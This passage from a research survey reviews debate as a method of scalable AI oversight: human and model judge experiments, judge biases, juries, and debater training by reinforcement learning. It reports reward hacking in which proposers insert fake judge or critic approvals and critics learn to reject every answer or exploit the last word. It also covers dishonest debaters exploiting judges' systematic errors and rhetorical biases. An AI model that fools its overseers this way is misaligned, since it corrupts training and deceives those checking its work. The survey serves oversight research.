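| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | 0.625 | 0.541 | 0.625 | 0.575 |

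Elasky and colleagues count the first two rows as successes because debate beat consultancy there. But in every row, consultancy, in which the proposer defends its own solution, made the judge perform worse than it did with the solution alone. For gpt-oss, debate only brought performance back to the solution-alone level, and the smallest judge would have done better without debate or consultancy. Showing the judge only the solution is also closest to ordinary RLAIF, so it is the more relevant baseline for a developer. On code and grids, debate also beat this stricter baseline in the three successful pairings, by 15 to 19 points.

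Mathematics may also be a poor test of debate when only the final answer counts. Elasky and colleagues left it out of the first version of the post because models kept reaching correct answers through nonsensical steps, even on problems published only months earlier. A critic who rightly attacks such a step pushes the judge towards rejecting a correct answer.

### Is the gain real, and is it debate?

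One reader of the post, who had worked on earlier debate experiments, objected to macro-F1. Consultancy makes judges more inclined to accept, and macro-F1 penalises a judge that favours one verdict, even if it is just as able as a balanced judge to tell correct solutions from incorrect ones. In the invented table above, the judge who tosses a coin outscores the one who accepts everything, although neither can tell the difference. Debate could therefore appear to help just by making judges accept less often.

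In reply, Elasky and colleagues calculated what random judges would score with the same rates of acceptance. The Qwen3.5-35B judge accepted 79% of the code solutions after debate and 86% after consultancy. Guessing at those rates would give macro-F1 scores of 0.498 and 0.487, a difference of about one point where the experiment found 14. They also used Youden's *J*, the share of correct solutions accepted minus the share of incorrect ones accepted:

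*J* = *a*/(*a* + *c*) − *b*/(*b* + *d*)

A judge that guesses has an expected *J* of zero, however often it accepts. In the invented table, *J* is 0.3 after consultancy, 0.6 after debate and 0 for both ignorant judges. In the actual experiments, the gains in *J* were significant in all five cases that the post counts as successes, two of them in mathematics. Accuracy also rose, by 8 to 11 points on code and grids and by 2.5 and 5 points in mathematics. The objection to the metric is correct in principle, but it does not explain these results.

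The same reader also thought that a critic who may agree is not an adversary, and that the format "just sounds like a scaffolded grader", an aid to marking answers. Elasky and colleagues agreed that their format is non-adversarial. They had chosen it, at Kenton's suggestion, as the fairest comparison with open consultancy, and they proposed rewards that could turn it into a game. If the two models disagree, one gains and the other loses. If they agree, both are penalised when they are wrong and receive nothing otherwise. They plan to train models on this game and on the zero-sum version.

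This is the more serious objection for oversight. If the critic can be trusted, a developer could use its verdict directly, without the weaker judge. The judge is needed in case the critic is mistaken or dishonest, and these critics had no incentive to mislead. The experiments show that an honest second opinion improves a weak model's marking, but they do not test whether lies are harder to defend than to refute.

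### Debaters far ahead of the judge

Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, examined what happens as the gap in ability between the players grows. Thirteen models each served as both debater and judge, on 20 questions from each of four sets. The debaters defended opposite answers, and the judge won by choosing the right one. Engels and colleagues gave each model separate Elo ratings as debater and as judge, and compared these with its rating on Chatbot Arena, a public ranking they used as a rough measure of general ability.

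On TruthfulQA, where nothing was hidden from the judge, more capable models were better judges but had no higher ratings as debaters. Results were similar on QuALITY and PrOntoQA, while on BoolQ both ratings changed little with capability. Engels and colleagues find this promising, because a judge does not seem to need to keep up with increasingly persuasive debaters. But stronger debaters also did not help the judge, as they had when the judge could not see the story. Kenton and colleagues likewise found that stronger debaters raised accuracy only slightly, and least where the judge could see everything.

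From these trends, Engels and colleagues estimated how well a weak model could supervise one rated 400 points higher, if necessary through a chain of intermediate models that each supervise the next. They estimated that debate would succeed 51.7% of the time, compared with 9.4 to 13.5% for three other oversight games, such as finding a deliberately planted flaw in a program. This comparison overstates debate's advantage because a judge who tosses a coin is right half of the time, as Engels and colleagues point out, whereas a random player almost never wins the other games. The models they tested spanned only 274 points, so the estimates for a 400-point gap are extrapolated.

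Their results seem to contradict those of Elasky and colleagues, whose judges did about as well as the critic regardless of the judges' own ability. The difference is probably due to the rules. When two debaters must take opposite sides, the judge learns nothing from the fact that one of them supports an answer, and has to weigh the arguments. A critic that is free to agree reveals its honest opinion in its first statement, and a weak judge can copy it.

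The weakest judges may be unable to weigh opposed arguments. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) compares debate with a format in which two models work through their disagreement step by step until they reach a consensus. With GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 as the two models, the weakest judge did 6.3% better on average with the collaborative format than with debate, while two stronger judges did 2.8% and 3.7% worse. The proposed explanation is that a weak judge can check an agreed line of reasoning more easily than it can settle a dispute. But a consensus protects the judge from a false answer only if at least one model would object to it. If both models make the same mistake, or both are deceptive, the judge sees no disagreement.

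## How judges' beliefs and biases affect verdicts

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, by Carro, Mester and colleagues, compares judges' initial beliefs with their verdicts after reading debates about science and technology. People's accuracy rose from 41% to 58%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85% to 79%. Claude was still more accurate after the debates, but they helped the people and, if anything, misled the model.

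A prior belief can decide a debate even if the judge reasons perfectly. By Bayes' rule,

odds after the debate = odds before the debate × *L*

where *L* is how many times likelier the judge would be to hear these arguments if the answer were right than if it were wrong. Suppose *L* is 4 for the true answer. A judge who gave that answer a 50% chance ends at 80%, and one who started at 30% ends at 63%. A third judge, who started at 10%, ends at 31% and still picks the wrong side. Bias makes this worse by distorting the judge's estimate of *L*. In 29% of the debates that judges decided wrongly in the 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, the dishonest debater had played to a false intuition of the judge.

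### Ten unfamiliar topics

Carro and colleagues chose ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well, such as exascale computing and mirror molecules, which are mirror images of the molecules found in living things. Each topic has a true and a false general statement, along with ten narrower pairs of statements. For supersonic aircraft, the general question is whether anyone has built one that flies reliably. In one of the narrower pairs, the first statement is that the United States banned supersonic passenger flights in the 1970s, and the second is that it paid for research in that decade but gave up because the idea was not viable. Someone who believes no such aircraft ever flew will tend to choose the second.

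The experiment used 507 people, each of whom took part in one session:

1. The participant chose one of the two general statements. About half chose the true one.
2. The participant chose one of two narrower statements and rated their confidence from 0 to 100.
3. In the debate condition, the participant read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, with three turns of up to 100 words each. In consultancy, the participant questioned a single copy.
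4. The participant chose again and gave a new confidence rating.

| Format | Judges | Right before | Right after | Adjusted *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 92 | 41.3% | 57.6% | 0.028 |
| Consultancy | 80 | 51.3% | 48.8% | 1.0 |
| Debate, then a question on a related subtopic | 89 | 50.6% | 58.4% | 1.0 |

The last column corrects for the number of tests in the study, because when many comparisons are made, some will look significant by chance. The gain from debate remains statistically significant after this correction. Consultancy raised judges' average confidence from 57 to 73 but did not improve their overall accuracy.

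Sixteen points probably overstates the effect, because the debate group happened to start well below the other groups and had more room to improve. Two other groups read debates in the same way before discussing them. Their accuracy rose from 52% to 63% and from 50% to 54%, but neither increase is significant after correction. Across all 324 people, accuracy rose by about ten points, from 48% to 59%. The debate group's final accuracy of 57.6% is also modest. With 92 judges, it is not clearly better than guessing, and those who began with the false general belief were still right only 44% of the time, up from 20%.

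Carro and colleagues suggest that the benefit carries over to related subtopics, because judges who answered a different question after the debate did about as well as those who answered the same one. But the improvement among judges who answered a different question was not significant, and the uncertainty range for the difference between the two groups runs from 15 points worse to 13 points better, so the data are compatible with almost any amount of transfer. The team also wrote the statements itself and did not have experts check them. It counts as true the statement that 3D printing has enabled the fabrication of human organs, which is debatable.

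### Contested claims about COVID-19

In *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025) studied claims about COVID-19, a subject on which people already hold firm views. They recruited 34 people who accepted the scientific consensus and 34 sceptics as judges. The judges assessed claims that experts had checked against journal articles, such as the claim that homemade cloth masks block fewer particles than surgical ones. The debaters were copies of GPT-4o with source documents, so they had information the judges lacked. Judges could question them over three rounds, and each format had 448 sessions.

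| Judges | Debate, before → after | Consultancy, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Mainstream | 64.2% → 71.1% | 63.4% → 55.9% |
| Sceptical | 62.0% → 69.0% | 59.3% → 64.3% |
| All | 63.2% → 70.1% | 61.4% → 60.0% |

In the paper's headline results, final accuracy was higher with debate than with consultancy, by 15.2 points among mainstream judges and 4.7 among sceptics, though the difference among sceptics is not statistically significant. Debate itself raised accuracy by about seven points in each group. Roughly half of the 15.2-point gap arose because consultancy made mainstream judges less accurate. When they had the right answer and the consultant argued against it, only 39.5% kept it.

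In Rahman and colleagues' study, the sceptics started out almost as accurate as the mainstream judges, so a person's general view of the pandemic hardly predicted whether they were wrong about a particular claim. The corresponding groups in Carro and colleagues' newer study started at 20% and 62% accuracy. This makes the newer study a more direct test of whether debate can correct a mistaken belief, although its topics give people little reason to care about being right. It also avoids having the same people judge several debates, which Rahman and colleagues did.

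Both studies recorded changes in each direction, and these reveal a pattern that the overall accuracy hides:

| Judges | Format | Right at first, then wrong | Wrong at first, then right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carro and colleagues, all | Debate | 4 of 38 (11%) | 19 of 54 (35%) |
| Carro and colleagues, all | Consultancy | 18 of 41 (44%) | 16 of 39 (41%) |
| Rahman and colleagues, at least 70% confident | Debate | 13% | 33% |
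| Rahman and colleagues, at least 70% confident | Consultancy | 27% | 42% |

Far fewer judges who started out right changed their minds under debate than under consultancy, but debate did not correct a larger share of the judges who started out wrong. A consultant persuades people whichever side it defends, while an opponent in a debate gives a judge with a correct belief a reason to keep it. For oversight, debate is therefore most useful when a capable model could argue the judge out of a correct view, and less useful when the judge starts out firmly wrong.

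Judges' confidence was also more realistic after debate than after consultancy. Rahman and colleagues measured this with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome, where lower is better. The score was 0.231 after debate and 0.335 after consultancy. Someone who always answered 50% would score 0.25, so judges did slightly better than that after debate and worse after consultancy.

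### Model judges

Carro and colleagues showed the same debates to eight language models. The models already knew most of the facts, which left little to correct, so in a second set of runs the researchers told each model to hold either the true or the false general belief, in equal numbers.

| Judge | Own beliefs, before → after | Instructed beliefs, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 84.9% → 90.4% (*p* = 0.044) | 51.5% → 52.5% |
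| Gemini 3 Flash | 92.9% → 96.0% | 52.5% → 53.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 91.8% → 91.3% | 50.3% → 60.1% (*p* < 0.001) |
| GPT-4o | 86.4% → 84.9% | 53.8% → 60.9% (*p* = 0.022) |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 85.3% → 79.0% (*p* = 0.068) | 52.3% → 50.8% |

The *p*-values are corrected, and changes reported without one are far from significant. The paper's title overstates these results. GPT-5.2 corrected its judgments through debate, and two other models did so when they started from beliefs they were instructed to hold. Claude Sonnet 4's decline could be due to chance. The clearest failure was Gemma-3-4B, a much smaller model, which fell from 72% to 48% (*p* < 0.01). Whether debate helps a model judge evidently depends on the model, and GPT-5.2 and the Gemini models may not be sufficiently weaker than Claude Opus 4.5 to represent the overseers the title refers to.

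When instructed to hold a belief, Claude Sonnet 4 tended to side with whichever debater agreed with it. Debate moved judges with the true belief from 91% to 93% and those with the false belief from 13% to 8%, and the shift was larger when the final question concerned a related subtopic. Consultancy, which has a single advocate, could move Claude in either direction: the first group fell to 75% and the second rose to 21%. In debate, Claude could choose the advocate it already agreed with. This resembles confirmation bias, the tendency to favour information that supports an existing belief, but Claude may also have been following its instructions, which were to answer from its assigned viewpoint and to revise that viewpoint if the debate gave good reasons.

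Rahman and colleagues had found model judges more promising. Models given invented personal profiles and beliefs about COVID-19 reached 78.5% accuracy after debate, compared with 70.1% for people and 69.8% for models without profiles. Knowledge from training could explain much of these models' lead over people, since COVID-19 is extensively documented.

### When the judge knows what the model thinks

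Experiments usually hide which answer the model itself would give, but in practice the judge will often know or guess it. Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*, studied how knowing the model's answer affects people's attempts to check it. Their main experiment tested open consultancy rather than debate. Each of the 106 participants answered 48 questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and translation from Lojban, an invented language. They saw GPT-4's answer, knew that its answers were usually correct, and then spent about 20 minutes per question researching online. Half also received a list of points to look into, written by GPT-4.

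The research raised people's confidence in the model's answer even when that answer was wrong. Many participants said they had found nothing to contradict it. Participants were right 73% of the time with the list and 74% without it. The model was right 75% of the time, so they would have done about as well by accepting all of its answers.

Recchia and colleagues attribute the rising confidence to confirmation bias. Some of it may have been reasonable, because failing to find an objection to an answer is weak evidence that the answer is right, and confidence rose less when the model was wrong. Either way, confidence in a model makes its errors harder to expose. A judge who knows that a model is right 75% of the time starts with odds of 3 to 1 in its favour, and the evidence from a debate must outweigh those odds to expose an error. If the model is right 99% of the time, the odds are 99 to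 1. A sensible judge therefore needs a stronger objection to overrule a more reliable model.

An earlier experiment by the same team was closer to debate. In it, 192 people chatted with GPT-3.5 about difficult questions, and half of them also saw a short argument for each answer. Participants answered correctly 69% of the time without the arguments and 73% with them, while the model alone scored 75%.

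### Tricks of presentation

A debater who knows nothing about a particular judge's beliefs can still exploit habits that most people share. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, planted four such devices in debates about detective stories. One debater accused the culprit and the other an innocent suspect, and the judge read six speeches without seeing the story. In the altered versions, one side did one of the following:

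- It exploited anchoring, the tendency to cling to the first information received.
- It made its case at greater length.
- It used fallacies, such as a false choice between two options.
- It used technical or legal jargon.

Each device was used sometimes by the side that accused the culprit and sometimes by the other side. Across 369 judges, the devices moved verdicts by 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). If the judges would otherwise have split evenly, about 59% would choose that side. The estimates for the four individual devices ranged from 7.1 points for fallacies to 11.1 for length, but none was statistically significant by itself.

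Three in ten judges of the altered debates could identify, when asked after their verdict, which side had used a device. They chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the device may have helped them resist it, or they may have assumed that the side they had already rejected was the biased one. Among judges who explained their reasoning, those who relied on physical evidence were right 77% of the time, compared with 46% for the others.

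The study is weaker evidence about debate than its title implies, because the opponent never got to respond to the manipulation. Liu and colleagues rewrote only the manipulated side's speeches, so the other side's rebuttals still addressed the original wording. The longer speeches also contained an extra reason, so judges who found them more convincing were not responding to length alone. The team kept an altered debate only if it had swayed at least one of six model judges and pushed none the other way. The 8.6-point figure therefore comes from devices selected because they worked. It is still relevant, since a trained debater would also keep what works.

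Judges were right 63% of the time when the debater accusing the real culprit spoke first and 41% when that debater spoke second. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards the first speaker. But there were only four stories, each with a fixed speaking order, so the gap could also arise if the culprit was easier to identify in the stories where that debater spoke first.

In *When Persuasion Overrides Truth in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (Agarwal and Khanna, 2025), one model explained the correct answer to a TruthfulQA question in neutral terms, while another defended a common misconception with emotion and no sign of doubt. A judge built on the same model read both answers once, with no rebuttals. The main measure was the share of the judge's total confidence that went to wrong verdicts, so mistakes counted more when the judge was more confident.

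All five models, which had 3 to 14 billion parameters, sometimes chose the falsehood with high confidence. They were misled least when each answer was limited to about 90 to 120 words. Very short answers may give the judge too little information, and long ones leave more room for rhetoric. Surprisingly, most of the models did worse on ordinary questions than on those designed to be tricky.

Agarwal and Khanna never had both sides argue in the same tone, so their results do not separate the effect of confidence from the effect of the judge's ignorance. In one of their examples, the judge has to name a Spanish club with a white and black kit that helped found the national football league. The answer is Real Union, but a judge who did not know this might well pick Real Madrid even if both sides spoke plainly. Earlier evidence from the same question set, TruthfulQA, also suggests that persuasion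 is not the main problem. Kenton and colleagues read 12 wrongly judged debates in 2024 and found only two that the dishonest side had won by drawing an inattentive judge towards part of the question.

### Errors a debater can aim for

In these experiments, people chose the questions and instructed the debaters. A debater trained to win could look for the judge's weak points itself. Kenton and colleagues have since observed this in training. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) warned that a debater might find a "bug" in the human judge. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) describes the same effect in research by AI agents, where the mistakes that remain after optimisation are mainly those that human reviewers are least likely to catch.

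Voudouris, Witte and Akata (2026), as summarised by Carro and colleagues, argue that when a protocol narrows a dispute to one small claim, a dishonest debater can win if the judge's errors are systematic. In the debate about the account with a million transactions, suppose the judge reads 99% of transactions correctly but always misreads refunds. Alice puts her false figure at a refund. Bob correctly traces the error to that line, but the judge checks it and sees nothing wrong, so Bob loses despite playing perfectly. The judge needs to be accurate on the claims a debater can steer towards, and a high average accuracy doesn't guarantee that. For the same reason, *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* requires a limit on false passes that holds whatever the model does.

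A jury is one possible remedy. If three judges each independently misjudge 10% of claims, the majority is wrong on only 2.8%. But if all three misread refunds, the majority will too, and adding similar judges won't help. With a diverse jury, a dishonest debater has to find a claim that fools most of its members.

### What happened when judges formed panels

Carro and colleagues provide the first substantial test of this idea, although they did not set up the human juries in advance. They sorted 216 people who had read debates into 72 groups of three, so that everyone in a group had read the same debate. The majority was right in 43.1% of groups before the debate and 62.5% after it. With votes weighted by the judges' confidence, the figures were 45.8% and 65.3%. Both gains from debate remain statistically significant after correction (*p* = 0.028).

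These gains of 19 points make the debates look more effective than they were, since the same 216 people improved by 13 points individually. A majority vote lowers accuracy when most of its members are wrong and raises it when most are right. These judges' individual accuracy rose from below 50% to above it, so voting made the gain larger. Many of them also contributed to the single-judge results, so the votes are not independent evidence that debate works. Weighting votes by confidence produced only two more correct groups, 47 instead of 45.

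Judges' confidence was some guide to their accuracy. Among judges who had read a debate, 61% were right overall, compared with 74% of those who rated their confidence at 75 or higher. AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute, lists as an open question whether weighting human ratings by confidence would improve the training of models. These figures are mildly encouraging, but consultancy raised judges' confidence without raising their accuracy.

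Discussing the debate did not reliably improve judges' accuracy. Judges who talked it over for three to ten minutes went from 63.0% to 62.2% accuracy, while their average confidence rose from 66 to 71. Among people who discussed it with two language models, accuracy rose by three points, which is not significant.

Panels of model judges allowed a closer look at diversity. Carro and colleagues gave each panel of three or seven models a majority of one for either the true or the false general belief. The main results after discussion were:

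| Panel | Before discussion | After discussion | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seven copies of Claude Sonnet 4 | 50.9% | 48.1% | 0.13 |
| Seven judges drawn from five models | 58.3% | 64.3% | 0.006 |
| Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, forced to agree | 49.0% | 44.0% | 0.022 |

Judges in the minority tended to give in to the majority. In panels of seven identical models, judges instructed to hold the true belief gave up a correct answer 16.5% of the time, while those with the false belief switched to a correct answer 8.6% of the time. In the diverse panels, the first rate fell to 11.1% and the second rose to 27.8%. Voting among copies of Claude brought no significant gain, and seven judges were no more accurate than three. This fits Voudouris and colleagues' prediction that adding judges with the same bias does not help.

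Disagreement on a panel can reflect unreliable judging rather than useful diversity. A jury needs members who make different errors but are each right more often than not. In *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025), a jury of AI models scored 60 debates and was unanimous on only 38.3% of decisions. The paper treats this as a sign of poor reliability and bases its main conclusions on other evidence.

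There is therefore some evidence for diverse juries, but it is limited. The mixed panels combined different models and also gave each judge an invented demographic profile, so either could explain the gain. Carro and colleagues did not test voting in diverse panels, which would avoid the pressure to conform. Their debaters defended assigned statements and could not search for claims that a particular jury would get wrong. Testing the theoretical argument would require debaters who know which judges they face and can choose where the dispute ends.

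In *AI alignment is a human problem*, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues call for a research programme on such weaknesses in human supervision, drawing on the cognitive and social sciences. They name five bottlenecks: biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, limited reasoning about what might have happened otherwise, and lack of expertise. A more diverse jury directly addresses biased judgement, but its members may all lack the expertise to follow the argument, and then their errors are likely to coincide again.

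## Training debaters by reinforcement learning

Most of the debates described so far were between existing models that were not trained further. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters to win but assigned each side its answer, so training could improve only the arguments. An experiment on whether debate makes a model's own answers more accurate has to let the model choose an answer, train it on the judge's verdicts and then test it on new questions. Two teams reported such experiments in 2026, and a third imitated training by selecting among an existing model's outputs.

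### One training step

Kenton and colleagues trained a model on mathematics problems in the proposer and critic format. One step of their training runs as follows:

1. The proposer reads a problem, reasons privately, and writes a solution that ends in a final answer.
2. The critic, which is the same model with different instructions, reads the solution, reasons privately, and writes a short critique.
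3. A weaker judge reads the exchange and votes eight times on whether the final answer is correct. The judge is frozen, meaning that training never changes it.
4. The proposer receives *r*, its share of the votes, and the critic 1 − *r*.
5. The training algorithm adjusts the model so that, in each role, responses with high rewards become more likely.

Researchers call this self-play, because one model plays both sides and learns from both. For step 5, the algorithm has to compare responses that started from the same position. It picks one turn at random, keeps everything before it fixed, and has the model write several versions of that turn, each leading to its own verdict. Suppose it picks the first turn, and four solutions to the same problem score 1, 0.75, 0.25 and 0. A common rule subtracts the average, here 0.5, from each score. Training then makes the first two solutions more likely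 and the other two less likely. If the algorithm picks the second turn, it compares several critiques of one solution in the same way.

Training doesn't use the correct answer, so the proposer has a reason to be right only if the judge accepts right answers more often than wrong ones. The strength of that incentive is the difference between the two rates. If the judge accepts 90% of right answers and 30% of wrong ones, being right raises the proposer's average reward by 0.6. Judge hacking removes the incentive, whether the proposer finds a way to make the judge accept every answer or the critic finds a way to make it reject every answer.

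Kenton and colleagues think a critic may even lie, as long as the proposer's solutions become correct, because users will see only those solutions. They compare the critic to a lawyer who makes the strongest possible case regardless of guilt.

### Selecting outputs instead of training

A training run is expensive to repeat for every variation in the rules. In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), Gould and colleagues at Arcadia Alignment, a research group, imitate training with nested best-of-N sampling. The models' weights stay the same, and only the choice among their outputs changes:

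1. Claude Sonnet 4.6 writes 50 solutions to a problem, and 50 critiques of each solution.
2. A weaker judge, Qwen3.6-35B, reads each solution with each critique and gives a probability that the solution is correct.
3. For each solution, a formula gives more weight to the critiques that lower this probability most. The weighted average of the judge's scores becomes the solution's value.
4. The same formula gives more weight to the solutions with the highest values.
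5. The proposer's accuracy is the total weight on solutions that are actually correct.

The formula describes a player who draws *n* items at random from a pool of *N*, with repeats allowed, and keeps the best. If rank *N* is the best and rank 1 the worst, the player keeps the item of rank *k* with probability

(*k*/*N*)^*n* − ((*k* − 1)/*N*)^*n*

The first term is the probability that all *n* draws have rank *k* or lower. The second is the probability that they all rank below *k*, in which case the player never drew item *k*. With *N* = 50 and *n* = 10, the top solution is chosen with probability 1 − 0.98¹⁰, or about 18%, compared with 2% for a solution picked at random. The ten best together have a probability of 89%, and the worse half has 0.1%. An experimenter can strengthen the proposer and the critic separately by changing *n* for each, without generating new text.

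The method is cheaper than training a large model many times, but it is still expensive. Adding a third turn, with 20 rebuttals to each critique, takes more than 52,000 model calls and costs about $500 per problem. The main experiments used 28 problems that Sonnet 4.6 solved on at most 60% of its attempts. The problems came from LiveCodeBench (programming contests), ARC-AGI-1 (grid puzzles) and miniF2F (theorems to prove in the proof checker Lean).

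Without a critic, stronger selection on LiveCodeBench made the judge approve more solutions, but fewer of them were correct. The selection had overfitted to the judge, favouring solutions that the judge wrongly approved. On the grid puzzles, by contrast, selection alone raised accuracy by about 20 points. Adding a critic countered the overfitting on the programming and Lean problems, where the judge became stricter and accuracy rose.

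Rebuttals raised accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, but they hurt on Lean proofs because the judge approved more of the proposer's solutions and fewer of those were correct. Arcadia Alignment also tried giving the proposer as much extra thinking as the longest debate contained. Debate still did better on programming and puzzles, but the extra thinking did better on Lean.

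The most surprising finding is that replacing an average critique with the best of ten made almost no difference to the proposer's accuracy on any of the three kinds of problem. If this holds in real training, a developer could use a fixed critic instead of training two players to compete, which is the core of the 2018 proposal.

Arcadia Alignment does not consider the result conclusive. The estimates become noisier as the formula concentrates on fewer samples, so a small benefit could have gone undetected. The supposedly unoptimised critic was also strong, because each solution's value was an average over many critiques, whereas ordinary training usually uses one critique per solution. In a follow-up analysis, this averaging helped a great deal, while favouring the most damaging critiques added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal.

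Selecting the critic did help on five of the ten programming problems, apparently because the strongest critiques contained an input on which the program fails. One of these problems is to find the average number of random steps needed to visit every node of a tree with *N* arms of length *M*. The proposer's formula was *NM*(*NM* + *N* − 1), which fits the example in the problem statement but is wrong in general. The judge gave the program a 59% chance of being correct after a critique that reported no failures in several small cases, and zero after one that presented *N* = 2, *M* = 1 as a counterexample.

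The winning critique also contained a mistake. For this case the proposer's formula gives 6, and the critic said the right value is 4. The right value is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first arm, one step back, and three more on average to reach the second arm. The critic was right that the formula fails, but its arithmetic was wrong, and the judge accepted the critique anyway. The same judge might accept an equally confident counterexample against a correct program.

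Selection differs from training in ways that could hide such issues. It can only choose among texts the model already writes, and it treats each problem separately, so it cannot discover a trick that works on every problem. The debaters also had no private reasoning. Critics often listed several supposed flaws and withdrew them before reaching a real one, which probably made the judge trust them less.

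### Critics that attack every answer

Wells and colleagues did train their models, using copies of Qwen3-30B as debaters, Llama 3.1 8B as the weaker judge, and the harder problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition questions. One debate format ended after a single critique. In a longer one, the proposer then wrote a rebuttal and the critic had the last word. For comparison, they trained one proposer by RLVR and another with no opponent, which they call consultancy. Because the proposer picks its own answer, this is open consultancy, and as a training method it amounts to RLAIF.

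The proposer's accuracy on new problems rose in every run. With Llama as the judge, both debate formats ended with higher accuracy than consultancy and lower accuracy than RLVR. With Qwen3-30B itself as the judge, the methods' results were hard to tell apart, probably because this judge could recognise nearly all correct solutions from the start.

Meanwhile, the judge's verdicts became worse. In the longer format with Llama, they declined sharply after the first 50 training steps, mainly because the judge rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh and emotional terms, calling it, for example, incomplete and below the standard of a proof. It also learned to call a solution correct in its first critique and then attack it in the final turn, when the proposer could no longer reply.

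Accuracy can rise despite such verdicts as long as right answers still receive more reward on average than wrong ones. But training pushes the critic to keep lowering the judge's acceptance rate for both. If the judge accepted only 3% of right answers and 1% of wrong ones, the average reward for a right answer would be only 0.02 higher, and chance variation in the votes could easily obscure that difference.

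The experiment is only an early sign that debate training can work. The published results come from a single run of each method. Wells and colleagues had spent more effort on the instructions for debate than on those for consultancy, and they had not yet tested a critic that does not learn. They attribute the critic's behaviour to a flaw in the rules, which give the critic the last word and no reason to be honest.

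### Higher accuracy that lasts

Kenton and colleagues, a team at Google DeepMind, ran the larger experiment. They trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as the judge. The problems resembled those of the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, a contest for strong school students. The team used half of the problems for training and the other half for validation, to measure performance on problems the model had not trained on. The judge alone could solve 67% of the validation problems. The model in training started slightly below this level and soon passed it.

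| Training method | Source of the reward | Peak accuracy on validation problems |
|---|---|---|
| RLAIF | Judge reads the solution alone | 72.6% |
| Debate | Judge reads the solution and a critique | 74.7% |
| RLVR | Program compares the answer with the known one | 77.3% |

RLVR shows roughly what training can achieve when the reward contains no errors. The share of the distance between RLAIF and RLVR that debate recovered is

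(74.74 − 72.63) / (77.30 − 72.63) = 2.11 / 4.67 = 45%

The absolute gain is only two percentage points, but Kenton and colleagues attach more importance to what happened after accuracy peaked. Under RLAIF, accuracy fell while the reward kept rising. Under debate, accuracy levelled off about 40% of the way through training and stayed near its peak. Developers without an answer key cannot tell when accuracy has peaked, so they need a method that does not reduce it if training continues too long.

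To track judge hacking, they used the Matthews correlation coefficient (MCC), which measures how closely the judge's verdicts match the truth. As for macro-F1, *a* and *b* are the numbers of correct and incorrect solutions the judge accepts, and *c* and *d* the numbers of correct and incorrect ones it rejects. Then

MCC = (*ad* − *bc*) / √((*a* + *b*)(*a* + *c*)(*b* + *d*)(*c* + *d*))

A perfect judge scores 1, a judge that guesses scores about 0, and one that is always wrong scores −1. An invented example with 100 solutions, 70 of them correct, shows how the coefficient reacts when either player hacks the judge:

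| Stage | Correct solutions accepted (of 70) | Incorrect solutions accepted (of 30) | Proposer's average reward | Extra reward for being right | MCC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 63 | 9 | 0.72 | 0.60 | 0.61 |
| Proposer has hacked the judge | 68 | 24 | 0.92 | 0.17 | 0.29 |
| Critic has hacked the judge | 21 | 3 | 0.24 | 0.20 | 0.21 |

In the second row, the proposer's reward rises although its solutions are no better. Someone who watched only the reward would conclude that training was going well. The fall in the MCC reveals the problem, but a developer could calculate the MCC only for problems whose correct answers are known.

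In the training runs, the MCC fell steadily under RLAIF but stayed stable for much longer under debate. Kenton and colleagues also paired proposers and critics from slightly different points in training. Later proposers beat earlier critics more often until about 40% of the way through training, and critics improved for roughly the first quarter. After that, neither side improved consistently, and the team saw no clear sign of the cycles between honesty and lying that Irving and colleagues had feared.

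Kenton and colleagues give a 99.9% probability that debate has a higher peak accuracy than RLAIF. They pooled three RLAIF runs that differed only in their random seed, and four debate runs that differed in the critic's word limit or instructions. The calculation treats several attempts at the same problem as independent evidence, although they mostly succeed or fail together. The paper acknowledges that this makes the figure overconfident.

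The 45% figure is also fragile because it depends on a single RLVR run. Debate would have recovered 37% of the gap if that run had peaked one point higher, and 57% if it had peaked one point lower. On the other hand, comparing peaks favors RLAIF, because the team used the correct answers to locate each peak. A developer without those answers would probably stop training too late, and would then lose more under RLAIF than under debate.

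### What the players learned to write

Under RLAIF, the proposer learned to add remarks to its solutions, written in the name of the judge or a nonexistent critic, confirming that everything was correct. About 90% of solutions contained such remarks by 30% of the way through training, and nearly all did by 60%. Over the same runs, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial.

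In one sample problem, a boss adds nine letters to the top of a pile during the day, in order, and a secretary types from the top whenever there is time. Letter 8 is finished by lunch, and the task is to count the possible orders for typing the remaining letters. The proposer assumed that letter 9 always comes next and answered 128, the number of ways to choose which of the first seven letters remain. But letter 9 might already be finished or might arrive later in the afternoon, and the correct total is 704. After its answer, the proposer wrote a long series of imaginary approvals from a critic and a judge. The real judge repeated the argument step by step and accepted it.

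Such tricks work equally well on any problem, which helps to explain why the reward differed much less between training problems and new ones with a judge than under RLVR. Under RLVR, the reward was much higher on the training problems, as one would expect if the model had partly memorised them. The contrast became stronger when Kenton and colleagues trained on only a fifth of the problems. They conclude that learning to persuade a judge generalises more easily than learning mathematics, so a small number of hackable problems could affect a model's behaviour widely.

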